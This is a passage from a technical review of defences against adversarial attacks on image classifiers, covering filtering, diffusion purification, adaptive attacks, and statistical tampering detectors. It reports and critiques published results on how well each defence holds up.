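The paper's summary gives false-alarm rates of around 5%, but the rate on ImageNet was well above that. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 62% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1.3%.

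Detection also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On ImageNet, the detector caught 98–100% of the speck attacks and 92–100% of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attacks, but only 64% of BIM and 43% of FGSM images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 21% of the FGSM images. The detector misses an attack when the filter doesn't change the wrong label, because the two answers then agree and the score stays low.

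*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) varied only the strength of each attack and tested the detector on 100 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner's attack stopped fairly soon after changing a CIFAR-10 label, the average L2 distance was 0.27 and 32% of the images fooled both the classifier and the detector. When the attack continued to a distance of 1.42, 96% of the images fooled both. Spread evenly over the image, these distances would change each pixel value by about 1.3 and 6.5 grey levels. On MNIST, the share rose from 0% to 87% as the distance grew from 1.96 to 3.59.

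Stronger noise made these attacks harder for the program to detect. Sharma and Chen say the visible distortion was minimal for most of the images, but they didn't test this with viewers. They acknowledge that one of their attacks clearly distorted the digits.

### Blurring a deformed picture

Xiao and colleagues applied a 3 by 3 mean filter to images altered by their deformation attack, stAdv. Their three MNIST classifiers labelled 59%, 64% and 80% of the blurred images correctly, and their two CIFAR-10 classifiers 45% and 50%. Xiao and colleagues compare these results with about 70% for FGSM and about 80% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and conclude that stAdv is more robust.

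The comparison is weaker than it looks. It doesn't specify which images the 80% figure for FGSM refers to. That figure comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which pairs it with a distance of 2.05, the same distance it gives for unprotected MNIST digits. The 80% should therefore be compared with the 59–80% for stAdv on MNIST, not with the CIFAR-10 results. On digits, one of the three classifiers recovered from stAdv about as well as from pixel noise, and the other two did somewhat worse.

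This is still some evidence that deformations survive blurring better than pixel-level changes do. Both attacks stop just past the border between labels, so the difference should come mainly from the structure of the change. But the classifiers differed and the gaps ranged from 0 to 21 percentage points, so the advantage is uncertain.

For CIFAR-10, the closest comparison is the 2 by 2 median filter tested by Xu and colleagues, which gave 83–87% accuracy on images from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, 56% on BIM images and 38% on FGSM images. The 45–50% accuracy on stAdv images is far below the Carlini and Wagner result but within the range for pixel-level attacks as a whole. The filters and classifiers again differed. Blurring also removes detail from a 32-pixel image, so part of stAdv's apparent resistance may be damage from the filter. Xiao and colleagues don't report how much blurring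 lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

A mean filter restored about half the labels changed by deformations, even though it doesn't move a shifted edge back. Spreading the change over several pixels was probably enough to restore the labels of many borderline images.

### Fog on satellite pictures

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, tested filters against FogFool, an attack that adds artificial fog to satellite and aerial photographs. The fog changes pixel values without moving any pixels, but its pattern is smooth, like a deformation's flow field, and plainly visible. The attacker generates the fog from random patterns of several sizes, then adjusts it over 20 steps to mislead the classifier, with a slight blur after each step.

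In the final picture, the fog layer makes up 60% of each pixel's value and the original photograph 40%. Most of the fog layer is ordinary fog, since under the paper's settings the adjustments can change a final pixel value by at most about 10 grey levels. Unadjusted fog of this density left most classifiers with more than 90% of their normal accuracy, so the adjustments account for most of the attack's success.

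Zhuang and colleagues compared FogFool with PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong pixel-level attacks. The table gives attack success rates on photographs of 21 types of land use, for the two classifiers whose results after filtering appear as numbers:

| Attack | ResNet50, no filter | ResNet50, JPEG | DenseNet121, no filter | DenseNet121, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 21.6% | 100% | 23.8% |
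| AutoAttack | 100% | 28.1% | 100% | 22.8% |
| FogFool | 96.6% | 30.1% | 96.5% | 68.3% |

Total-variation smoothing removed much less of FogFool's effect than of the other two attacks' effects. This makes sense because a gradual change in brightness adds little to the sum that the filter reduces. JPEG compression, however, removed most of each attack's effect and left FogFool only two percentage points ahead of AutoAttack. Zhuang and colleagues attribute FogFool's resistance to its lower frequencies, but the JPEG result gives that explanation little support.

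Even the total-variation result may overstate the attack's resistance. That filter first discarded half the pixels at random, which may make a picture already 60% covered by fog hard to classify, whatever the fog's pattern. Running unadjusted fog through the same filter would show how much of the 68% comes from the attack.

The fog that FogFool adds is also visible without necessarily seeming suspicious, since a person looking at a satellite picture would probably take it for weather. Zhuang and colleagues judged this by eye and did not test it with viewers.

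### When the attacker knows about the filter

All the results so far come from attackers who ignored the filter, but an adaptive attacker takes it into account. Carlini and Wagner point out that a 3 by 3 mean filter is equivalent to one more layer at the start of the network. A filter followed by a classifier is therefore another classifier, and it can have its own adversarial examples.

When they attacked this combined network, the adversarial images were on average no farther from the originals than without the blur. Xiao and colleagues did the same with stAdv and succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The mean filter therefore gave practically no protection from noise or deformation against an attacker who knew about it.

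Rounding, JPEG compression and some other filters can seem to do better because they interfere with the attacker's calculations. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) classes this as a shattered gradient, one of three types of obfuscated gradient. The other two come from randomness in the defence and from long chains of computation that make gradients vanish or explode.

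Obfuscated gradients make adversarial examples harder to find with ordinary methods, but don't necessarily reduce their number. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper developed ways around all three types. A fair test must therefore use an attack suited to the defence. This also applies to tests of diffusion purification, which rebuilds pictures with a learned model, and of detectors that look for statistical traces of tampering.

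He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, carried out such tests on the filters used in feature squeezing. Their attacks succeeded on every image in all the cases below, so the useful measure is how much larger the changes had to be:

| Defence | Images | Average L2 distance without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit rounding | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| 3 by 3 median | MNIST | 1.38 | 1.29 |
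| Detector with rounding and median | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| 3-bit rounding | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| 2 by 2 median | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 |
| Detector with rounding and median | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |

The median filters did not make the attack harder, and on MNIST a 5 by 5 median made it easier, with a distance of 0.61. Rounding forced the attacker to make larger changes, but the distance of 0.945 on CIFAR-10 is still only about 4 grey levels per value when spread evenly. The detector includes the same rounding, so an image that evades the detector should normally evade rounding too, yet those images needed a distance of only 0.601. This suggests that the attack on rounding alone had not found the smallest changes that would work.

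The CIFAR-10 images that evaded the detector also scored as more normal than the originals, averaging 0.168 compared with 0.225.

Xu and colleagues replied by testing their detector on MNIST with a threshold of 0.0029, much stricter than the 0.3076 used in the version that He and colleagues had attacked. The adaptive attack now succeeded on 68% of digits when any wrong label would do, and on 44% and 24% for two choices of target label. Many of the successful images were so distorted that people could not recognise the digit or would find it suspicious. When Xu and colleagues capped the largest change at 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, the success rates fell to 1%, 0% and 0%.

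On digits, therefore, an adaptive attacker had to leave visible damage to evade the detector. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the test on photographs, which lack the large areas of pure black and white that make rounding effective. The CIFAR-10 results of He and colleagues suggest that an attacker could evade the detector on photographs with much less visible damage, although they used a simpler version of the detector.

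Xu and colleagues also varied the rounding cutoff at random around 0.5 to make the filter unpredictable. This cut the success rate of untargeted attacks from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three possible cutoffs raised it to 46.5%, but the digits became even more distorted.

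## Rebuilding the image with learned denoisers

A learned denoiser is a neural network trained on many pictures, so what it removes depends on what those pictures contained. A fixed filter, such as a median filter, erases a single bright pixel whether it is noise or a star, but a denoiser trained on photographs of the night sky can learn to keep the stars.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a picture into an internal code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from the code. Training usually minimises the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixel values. If the code is too small to hold every detail, the network learns to preserve patterns that are common in its training pictures, and fine noise that is rare in them tends to get lost.

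*Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier defences of this kind. MagNet used autoencoders to move attacked images closer to normal ones. HGD's denoiser was trained to reduce differences in the classifier's internal activations instead of between pixels, because a small remainder of the noise can grow as it passes through the classifier's layers.

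Song and colleagues tested a very small autoencoder with YOLOv5, a program that finds and labels objects. They trained it on 18,135 unaltered photographs of vehicles, then added a computer-graphics texture called Perlin noise to 999 others. The noise lowered YOLOv5's average precision from 0.289 to 0.164, and the autoencoder raised it only to 0.170, recovering about 5% of the loss. On a stricter measure, which requires the program to locate objects precisely, the autoencoder lowered the score from 0.168 to 0.160.

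The design probably explains much of this. Each picture has 400 by 400 pixels, or 480,000 values, but the autoencoder encodes it as 1,280,000, so little forced the network to discard the noise. The noise was also not optimised against YOLOv5, and Song and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the autoencoder.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a much stronger denoiser. It learns to estimate the random noise in its training pictures, which ranges from barely visible to overwhelming. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model in a defence called DiffPure. DiffPure adds random noise to the incoming picture, removes it with the diffusion model, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

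For an attacked picture x_a, the noisy version at time step t* is

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\, x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t^*)}\, n, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

Here n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and β sets how quickly noise replaces the image. Time runs from 0, when the image is unaltered, to 1, when it is almost pure noise. The reverse process starts at t* and removes a little noise at each step, while adding a smaller amount of fresh noise.

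In the usual schedule, β rises evenly from 0.1 to 20, and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The noise then has these strengths:

| Time step t* | Picture multiplied by | Noise relative to the picture, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.97 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 43 |
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 66 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 157 |

Even the smallest of these is about four times the usual attack budget of 8 levels. The added noise hides the attack without cancelling it. The diffusion model then reconstructs the underlying image, and it is unlikely to reproduce a faint grain that its training pictures did not contain.

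If t* is too small, enough of the attack remains visible for the model to reproduce it, while too large a value adds so much noise that the object is hidden too, and the model may draw a different one. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of attacked and clean pictures become more alike as noise increases. They also derive an upper limit on the distance between the purified picture and the clean one, which grows with t*.

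On CIFAR-10, increasing the noise level t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 91.0% to 89.0%, but raised accuracy under one type of attack from 77.4% to 81.4%. For a classifier that detects glasses on faces, a t* of 0.5 worked well, probably because glasses cover many pixels in a large photograph and remain recognisable under much heavier noise.

### Why a bent object may survive

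Suppose a vertical edge separates pixel values of 50 and 200, and an attacker moves it half a pixel to the left. One column of pixels then changes by 75 levels. At t* = 0.1, the added noise is about 43 levels per pixel, but averaging over ten pixels along the edge reduces it to about 14, so the edge's new position is still clear. Photographs contain edges in every position, so the new position is as plausible as the old one under the model, and denoising has no tendency to move the edge back.

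Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, give a simple mathematical version of this argument. They assume that pictures follow a Gaussian distribution, with a variance σᵢ² in each direction i in which a picture can change. One denoising step of size h multiplies a change in that direction by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma_i^2}$$

With h = 0.9, the step removes 90% of a change in a direction where pictures hardly vary (σᵢ² = 1), but less than 1% where they vary a lot (σᵢ² = 100). Adversarial grain lies mostly in low-variance directions. A smooth bend probably lies more in high-variance directions, because real objects differ in shape and position, but Liu and Wei did not test deformations.

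DiffPure could still undo some deformations. If an attack makes an edge jagged by moving neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, the added noise hides the small steps and the model may draw a straight edge. Smooth flows should therefore survive purification better than jagged ones. As with blurring, a slight change to the picture may also restore the label of a borderline image.

Nie and colleagues' results fit the prediction that deformations are harder to remove than noise. With t* = 0.125, their CIFAR-10 classifier was 88.2% accurate on ordinary pictures. Accuracy fell to 70.0% under L-infinity noise of up to 8/255, 70.9% under L2 noise of up to 1, and 55.0% under stAdv with a budget of 0.05. These budgets have different units, so the comparison holds only for these settings. Still, DiffPure beat the best earlier defences by 30 percentage points on L-infinity noise and 36 on L2 noise,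 but by only 5.4 on stAdv.

The best time step also differed by attack, at 0.15 for stAdv, 0.1 for L-infinity noise and 0.075 for L2 noise. These values come from the settings in the main experiments, though a later passage swaps the two noise values. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect has to choose a compromise value.

### The first tests were too easy

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the whole defence, including the purifier. Computing it takes a lot of memory, because the reverse process may run the diffusion model a hundred times and ordinary gradient calculation stores the intermediate results of every run. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. They also averaged gradients over 20 random draws of the noise.

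*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found that the adjoint method gives a poor gradient in practice because it depends on an approximate numerical solver. Lee and Kim replaced the full reverse process with a shorter one that removes the same total noise in fewer steps, and computed the gradient through that directly. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) later computed the gradient of the full process by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them all.

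All four groups tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the same type of classifier, t* = 0.1 and noise of up to 8/255:

| Test | Gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint method | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim | shortened process | 51.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | full process | 44.5% |
| Li and colleagues | full process | 45.8% |

The strongest attacks require a lot of computation. Li and colleagues ran the diffusion model 400,000 times for each picture, using 200 attack steps, 20 random draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw. Doubling the number of attack steps or draws did not make the attack noticeably stronger, which suggests that it is close to the limit for this type of attack.

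Accuracy also depended on the attack. Lee and Kim found that a smaller classifier with DiffPure was 63.6% accurate under AutoAttack but 46.8% accurate under PGD. Li and colleagues suggest that the defence's randomness disrupts AutoAttack's automatic step-size adjustment.

Other purifiers lost even more. GDMP, which steers the diffusion model towards the incoming picture, fell from 75.6% to 24.1% in Lee and Kim's tests. Steering preserves detail, but it can also preserve the attack, which is part of the incoming picture. DISCO, which predicts each clean colour value with a different kind of network, fell from 47.2% to zero.

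Lee and Kim also contradicted a recommendation by Nie and colleagues to combine purification with adversarial training. Under Lee and Kim's attack, putting a purifier in front of one adversarially trained model lowered its accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%. Purified images differ from the model's training images, which may explain part of the drop.

### Deformations in the later tests

Chen and colleagues also repeated the stAdv test and found that DiffPure's accuracy at t* = 0.125 was 12.9%, compared with the 55.0% that Nie and colleagues had reported. The classifiers differed, but the newer one was about as accurate on ordinary pictures, so the stronger attack probably explains most of the drop. Purification still helped a little, since models adversarially trained on noise were only 3–5% accurate in the same test. Laidlaw and colleagues' model, trained on LPIPS-limited attacks, reached 39.7%.

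The ADBM study tried to improve the purifier itself. DiffPure's diffusion model has only learned to recover clean pictures from noisy clean pictures, yet in use it receives noisy attacked ones. Li and colleagues therefore continued training the model on attacked pictures. If r is the attack's noise and α the value at the chosen time step, the model learns to predict

$$n + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha}}\, r$$

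instead of the random noise n alone. Multiplying this by √(1 − α) and subtracting it from the noisy picture leaves √α times the clean original, because both n and r cancel. A perfect prediction would therefore remove the attack completely in a single step. The attacks in training were L-infinity noise of up to 8/255.

The table compares the tests that used noise and deformation on CIFAR-10. The L2 budget is 1 unless stated otherwise.

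| Defence and test | No attack | L-infinity noise, 8/255 | L2 noise | stAdv, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, Nie and colleagues | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| DiffPure, Chen and colleagues | 87.5% | 40.6% | 75.6% (budget 0.5) | 12.9% |
| DiffPure, Li and colleagues | 92.5% | 42.2% | 60.8% | not tested |
| ADBM, Li and colleagues | 91.9% | 47.7% | 63.3% | not tested |

In Chen and colleagues' test, L-infinity noise fooled DiffPure on about 54% of the pictures it had labelled correctly, and stAdv fooled it on about 85%. This is the best evidence that deformations survive diffusion purification better than noise does, but it comes from one study of 512 small pictures. Li and colleagues did not test ADBM against a deformation attack. ADBM learned to subtract faint noise rather than move edges, so there is little reason to expect it to do better than DiffPure against deformations.

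Chen and colleagues report that their own defences do much better against stAdv, but these results look unreliable. One defence uses a diffusion model as the classifier. It adds noise to the picture, has the model predict that noise once for each category, and chooses the category with the smallest prediction error. Its accuracy was 93.55% both with and without stAdv, although L-infinity noise reduced it to 35.94%.

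Another of their defences adjusts each pixel value by at most 8/255 to make the picture more probable according to the diffusion model, then passes it to an ordinary classifier. An adjustment that small can't move a sharp edge back, yet stAdv reduced the number of correctly classified pictures by only two out of 512, most likely because the attack worked poorly against these defences. A stronger version might lower accuracy far more.

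### How much of the protection is luck?

DiffPure draws new random noise every time it runs, so the defence uses different random numbers from those the attacker prepared the picture against. This seemed to matter in Nie and colleagues' own results, where accuracy under L-infinity noise fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when they removed the randomness from the reverse process.

Liu and Wei measured the effect by fixing all the random numbers and letting the attacker use the same ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD noise fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a simpler attack, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. The noise patterns that worked best for two different sets of random numbers had a correlation of only 0.08. The standard remedy, averaging gradients over many sets, produced a pattern with a correlation of 0.17 with the best one for a particular set, so it solves only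 part of the attacker's problem.

The 23.7% is a pessimistic estimate for real use, because the attacker normally can't know the random numbers in advance. But an attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly gets new random numbers each time, and may need the defense to fail only once.

Most of the protection that remains comes from compression. Suppose two nearly identical pictures go through the purifier with the same random numbers. The results are usually much closer together than the originals were, so the purifier has shrunk the difference between them. Liu and Wei measured how much of a small random change remained, and compared it with accuracy under attack:

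| Noise steps, out of 1,000 | Size of a small change afterwards | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

As with fixed filters, an attack fails once too little of its effect remains to change the label. How much must remain varies from picture to picture, so more compression stops the attack on more pictures, including some that need only a tiny change to be misclassified.

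Purification, however, increased the average L2 distance between CIFAR-10 pictures and their originals from 1.08 after the attack to 3.64. Spread evenly over the picture, that is an increase from about 5 to about 17 grey levels per value. The purifier replaces the attacker's small, carefully chosen change with a larger one that usually does less harm, so a purified picture can get the right label while looking less like the original than the attacked picture did.

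### Diffusion denoised smoothing beyond classification

Randomised smoothing is a related defence with a mathematical guarantee. It classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and takes a majority vote. If the vote is clear enough, no change below a certain L2 size can alter the result. Diffusion denoised smoothing cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model first, so that an ordinary classifier can recognise it. The guarantee offers little protection from deformations, because their L2 distances are usually large.

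Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, tested the denoising part of this method with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, on four tasks. These were naming objects, outlining them, estimating distances and finding photographs of the same building. They used two noise settings, steps 10 and 396 out of 1,000. With the usual schedule, these correspond to noise of about 6 and 250 grey levels. The table gives results for the smallest model on pictures without an attack, plus one row for PGD noise of up to 3/255 without a defence:

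| Input | Naming accuracy | Outlining score | Distance error | Building search score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.9% | 79.3 | 0.55 | 84.5 |
| Clean, low-noise denoising | 95.5% | 79.0 | 0.58 | 83.8 |
| Clean, high-noise denoising | 80.6% | 61.3 | 0.79 | 62.0 |
| PGD noise, no denoising | 0.0% | 10.5 | 6.41 | 0.5 |

Denoising at low noise levels barely reduced performance, while denoising at high noise levels made every task much worse. The largest model was no more resistant to this decline, and its distance error rose by 57%. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat from the picture, so the model could not outline it.

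Low-noise denoising, which takes less computation, also gave much less protection. Naming accuracy was 46.3% under PGD, but only 2.2% under SIA, an attack that computes its noise over randomly shifted, flipped and resized copies of the picture. Both attacks were computed without the denoiser, and the defence was even less effective when attackers included it in their calculations.

High-noise denoising withstood every attack, but the attacks may have been too weak. Belousov and colleagues used 50 steps with one random draw each, while Li and colleagues needed 200 steps and 20 draws against a purifier that added less noise. Attacks that included high-noise denoising at every step did almost no damage even to undefended models, which suggests the gradients were too random to be useful.

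### Purification going into 2026

Evidence up to the end of 2025 shows that purification and adversarial training have different strengths. Adversarial training is clearly better against the exact noise that a model has trained on. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a leading adversarially trained model was 70.7% accurate under L-infinity noise of up to 8/255, compared with 47.7% for ADBM. Under L2 noise, which neither had seen in training, ADBM was 63.3% accurate, compared with 29.0% for the adversarially trained model.

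Purification works best when the attacker doesn't know about it. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure was 90.2% accurate against noise made for the undefended classifier, about two percentage points below its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Attackers who could submit pictures and see the outputs, but had no gradients, did no better. But an adaptive attacker with full access fools it on about half the pictures.

Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. The original DiffPure took 4.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture on one graphics card, which is too slow for many uses. Li and colleagues cut the time to 0.06 seconds by removing all the noise in a single step, and ADBM's average accuracy under attack was less than one percentage point lower than with five steps.

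Learned denoisers remain weak against attacks that change colour, as Nie and colleagues acknowledged in 2022. Li and colleagues tested Natural Color Fool, the recolouring attack from the SCOOTER study, on 100 ImageNet categories. Although the attacker knew nothing about the purifier, accuracy fell from 77.3% on ordinary pictures to 30.1% with DiffPure, and from 79.5% to 33.9% with ADBM.

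## Detecting tampering from image statistics

Some detectors look for traces of tampering in the picture, and others look in the activations inside the classifier.

### Traces in the Fourier spectrum

Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, built a detector that needs no access to the classifier. It applies the Fourier transform to each colour channel:

$$F(l,k) = \sum_{m,n} x(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i (lm + kn)/N}$$

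Here x(m, n) is a pixel value, N is the picture's width, and F(l, k) describes a wave that repeats l times in one direction and k times in the other. Each F(l, k) has a magnitude (the wave's strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The detector keeps only the magnitudes, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Logistic regression then multiplies each magnitude by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the picture is an attack.

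Harder and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 classifier, paired each successfully attacked picture with its original, and trained a separate detector for each type of attack. FGSM, BIM and PGD used a budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. The AUC in the table is the chance that a random attacked picture scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures, which is possible because half the test pictures were normal.

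| Attack on CIFAR-10 | AUC | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 98.5% | 2% |
| BIM | 97.8% | 93.5% | 7% |
| PGD | 97.9% | 93.3% | 6% |
| DeepFool | 60.9% | 53.2% | 40% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 56.1% | 51.0% | 42% |

The detector works well on attacks that use a full budget, but barely beats guessing on the two that look for the smallest change.

When Harder and colleagues gave the detector one quarter of the frequency range at a time, its AUC for BIM was 54% on the first quarter, 59% on the last, and about 98% on each of the two middle quarters. They conclude that adversarial noise is mainly in the middle frequencies, but the result may instead reflect how the frequencies were ordered. The magnitudes of an image's Fourier transform are symmetrical, so both ends of the range describe nearly the same frequencies. In the usual order, the lowest frequencies are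 at the ends and the highest, which represent fine detail, are in the middle. If the researchers used that order, the detector relies on fine detail, where photographs have a weak signal and noise stands out.

To catch the fainter attacks, Harder and colleagues applied the same transform to the classifier's activations. The AUC for DeepFool rose from 62% in the first layers to 95% in the last. This makes sense because even a tiny change to the picture must grow enough by the final layer to change the label. A detector that combined the phases from six layers had an AUC of 92% for DeepFool and 93% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but both figures fell to 84% on CIFAR-100.

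An operator rarely knows which attack to expect, so a detector should also work on attacks it wasn't trained on. The simple version trained on BIM did just as well on FGSM and PGD. Results were less consistent among the fainter attacks. A detector using the magnitudes of the activations, trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack, had an AUC of 33% on DeepFool, which is worse than guessing.

### Traces between neighbouring pixels

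Steganography hides a message in a picture by slightly changing its pixel values, and steganalysis is the search for such messages. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed using established methods from steganalysis and image forensics against adversarial attacks, since both fields have long dealt with opponents who try to avoid detection. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested this on ImageNet photographs.

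Detection relies on the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are related. In a patch of sky, a row might have the values (100, 101, 102, 103, 104), which rise by 1 each step. If an attacker alternately adds and subtracts one brightness level, the row becomes (101, 100, 103, 102, 105), and the steps become −1, 3, −1 and 3. Nobody would see the change, but this zigzag is unusual in a smooth area.

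Liu and colleagues' simpler set of features, SPAM, records how often each step follows each pair of earlier steps:

$$M_{a,b,c} = \Pr(\text{next step} = a \mid \text{last two steps} = b, c)$$

The smaller set uses only steps from −3 to 3, which gives 7³ = 343 combinations. Averaging the horizontal and vertical directions gives one group of 343 features, and averaging the diagonal directions gives another, for 686 in total. The larger set, SRM, predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 ways and counts the patterns formed by the prediction errors, giving 34,671 features.

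Liu and colleagues also made enhanced versions that give more weight to pixels an attacker is likely to change. For gradient attacks, they estimated that likelihood by computing the classifier's gradient for 100 randomly chosen wrong labels.

The decision comes from an ensemble of Fisher linear discriminants. Each one looks at a random subset of the features and finds the weighted sum that best separates normal from attacked pictures. The researchers trained a detector for each attack on 25,000 photographs and tested it on 10,000. Each cell gives the share of attacks caught, followed by the false-alarm rate:

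| Attack on ImageNet | SPAM | SRM | Enhanced SRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 94.3% / 5.1% | 97.9% / 2.4% | 98.1% / 1.9% |
| Iterated FGSM, 2/255 | 94.1% / 6.0% | 97.0% / 3.3% | 97.2% / 2.9% |
| Iterated FGSM, 8/255 | 96.0% / 3.9% | 98.1% / 2.0% | 98.8% / 1.2% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% / 14.5% | 94.9% / 5.6% | 95.3% / 5.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 67.8% / 30.4% | 90.9% / 11.9% | 93.4% / 7.7% |

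These detectors need large images, and Liu and colleagues say they do not work very well on the small images in MNIST or CIFAR-10. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph contains about 49,500 horizontal groups of three steps. If a particular combination of steps normally makes up 1% of these groups and an attack raises this to 1.2%, the count rises from about 495 to 594, which is more than four standard deviations if the groups are independent. A 32-by-32-pixel image has only 928 groups, so the same change adds about two to a count of nine, which could easily be chance.

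### Visible and detectable are different properties

Redgrave and Czajka found that people did poorly at recognising noise with a budget of 2/255. The enhanced SRM detector caught 98% of FGSM images at that budget, with a false alarm rate of 1.9%. It adds up tens of thousands of slightly unusual changes between neighbouring pixels, none of which would stand out alone to a person judging how the image looks.

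A visible change can also leave these statistics almost unchanged. If an attacker adds 10 levels to every red value, the picture turns reddish, but the differences between neighbouring pixels stay the same unless some values are capped at the maximum. In the Fourier spectrum, only the magnitude for average brightness changes. SmoothFool's smoothest noise is close to such a tint and can still fool a classifier.

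Random noise in a camera's sensor can make a photograph taken in dim light visibly grainy. This noise mostly cancels out in the classifier's score, but it can cause false alarms in tampering detectors. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, compared eight detectors, including NSS, which measures how pixel values vary around their local average. NSS flagged 6.6% of normal pictures in CIFAR-10 and 21.8% of those in Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs reduced in size. The researchers attribute the higher rate to noisy pictures in the training data.

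The same comparison shows that stronger noise helps some detectors and defeats others. LID, one of the eight, examines how a picture's activations are spaced among those of other pictures. The feature-squeezing detector compares the classifier's answers before and after filtering. These are the shares of attacks caught on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | NSS | LID | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 88% | 53% | 29% |
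| FGSM, 16/255 | 99.9% | 81% | 35% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 57% | 94% | 8% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 93% | 99% | 0.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 27% | 65% | 56% |

Stronger noise can make an attack easier or harder to detect, depending on the evidence the detector uses. Doubling the PGD budget raised the NSS detection rate from 57% to 93% because the pixel statistics became more abnormal. It also lowered the rate for feature squeezing from 8% to almost zero because the filters no longer changed the wrong label. LID's false-alarm rate ranged from 0.3% for the stronger PGD attack to 21% for Carlini and Wagner's attack because the researchers trained LID separately for each attack.

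### What a warp leaves behind

A deformation adds no grain, but the interpolation it uses leaves a different trace. For example, enlarging the pixel row (10, 20, 40) by inserting a pixel between each pair gives (10, 15, 20, 30, 40). Every second pixel is now exactly the average of its neighbours, a regularity that an ordinary photograph lacks.

Popescu and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling*, showed that a program can find such correlations in any part of a picture. A forger who pastes an object into a photograph often has to resize or rotate it, so the pasted part may carry a trace that its surroundings lack. As *Detection and Localization of Image Forgeries using Resampling Features and Deep Learning* (2017) explains, the program assumes that each pixel is either a weighted sum of its neighbours or unrelated to them. It alternates between estimating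 the weights and estimating how likely each pixel is to be such a sum. After resizing, these probabilities form a regular pattern across the picture, which produces sharp peaks in a Fourier transform.

This test is poorly suited to detecting adversarial deformations. A uniform half-pixel shift averages every pair of pixels in the same way, so it leaves no repeating pattern. In a flow from stAdv or ADef, the displacement and the interpolation weights vary irregularly across the image. The trace may also be faint. If stAdv moves content in photographs by about 0.06 of a pixel, as its reported figure probably means, a typical horizontal shift mixes 94% of one pixel with 6% of its neighbour.

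A detector could look for interpolation without relying on a repeating pattern. *Revealing Traces of Image Resampling and Resampling Antiforensics* (2017) describes one that fits a model predicting each pixel difference from nearby differences, then passes the fitted coefficients to a classifier. It is designed to detect both ordinary resampling and resampling disguised to avoid detection. A similar detector trained on adversarial flows might detect deformation-based attacks.

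Even a perfect interpolation detector would flag many untampered images, because most interpolation has nothing to do with tampering. Phones correct lens distortion, websites resize uploads, and many image classifiers need every picture resized to a fixed input size. Popescu and Farid demonstrated their method on uncompressed pictures and on JPEG and GIF files with minimal compression, which leaves out many of the pictures people share online. Strong JPEG compression can hide the traces of interpolation because JPEG blocks create their own repeating pattern.

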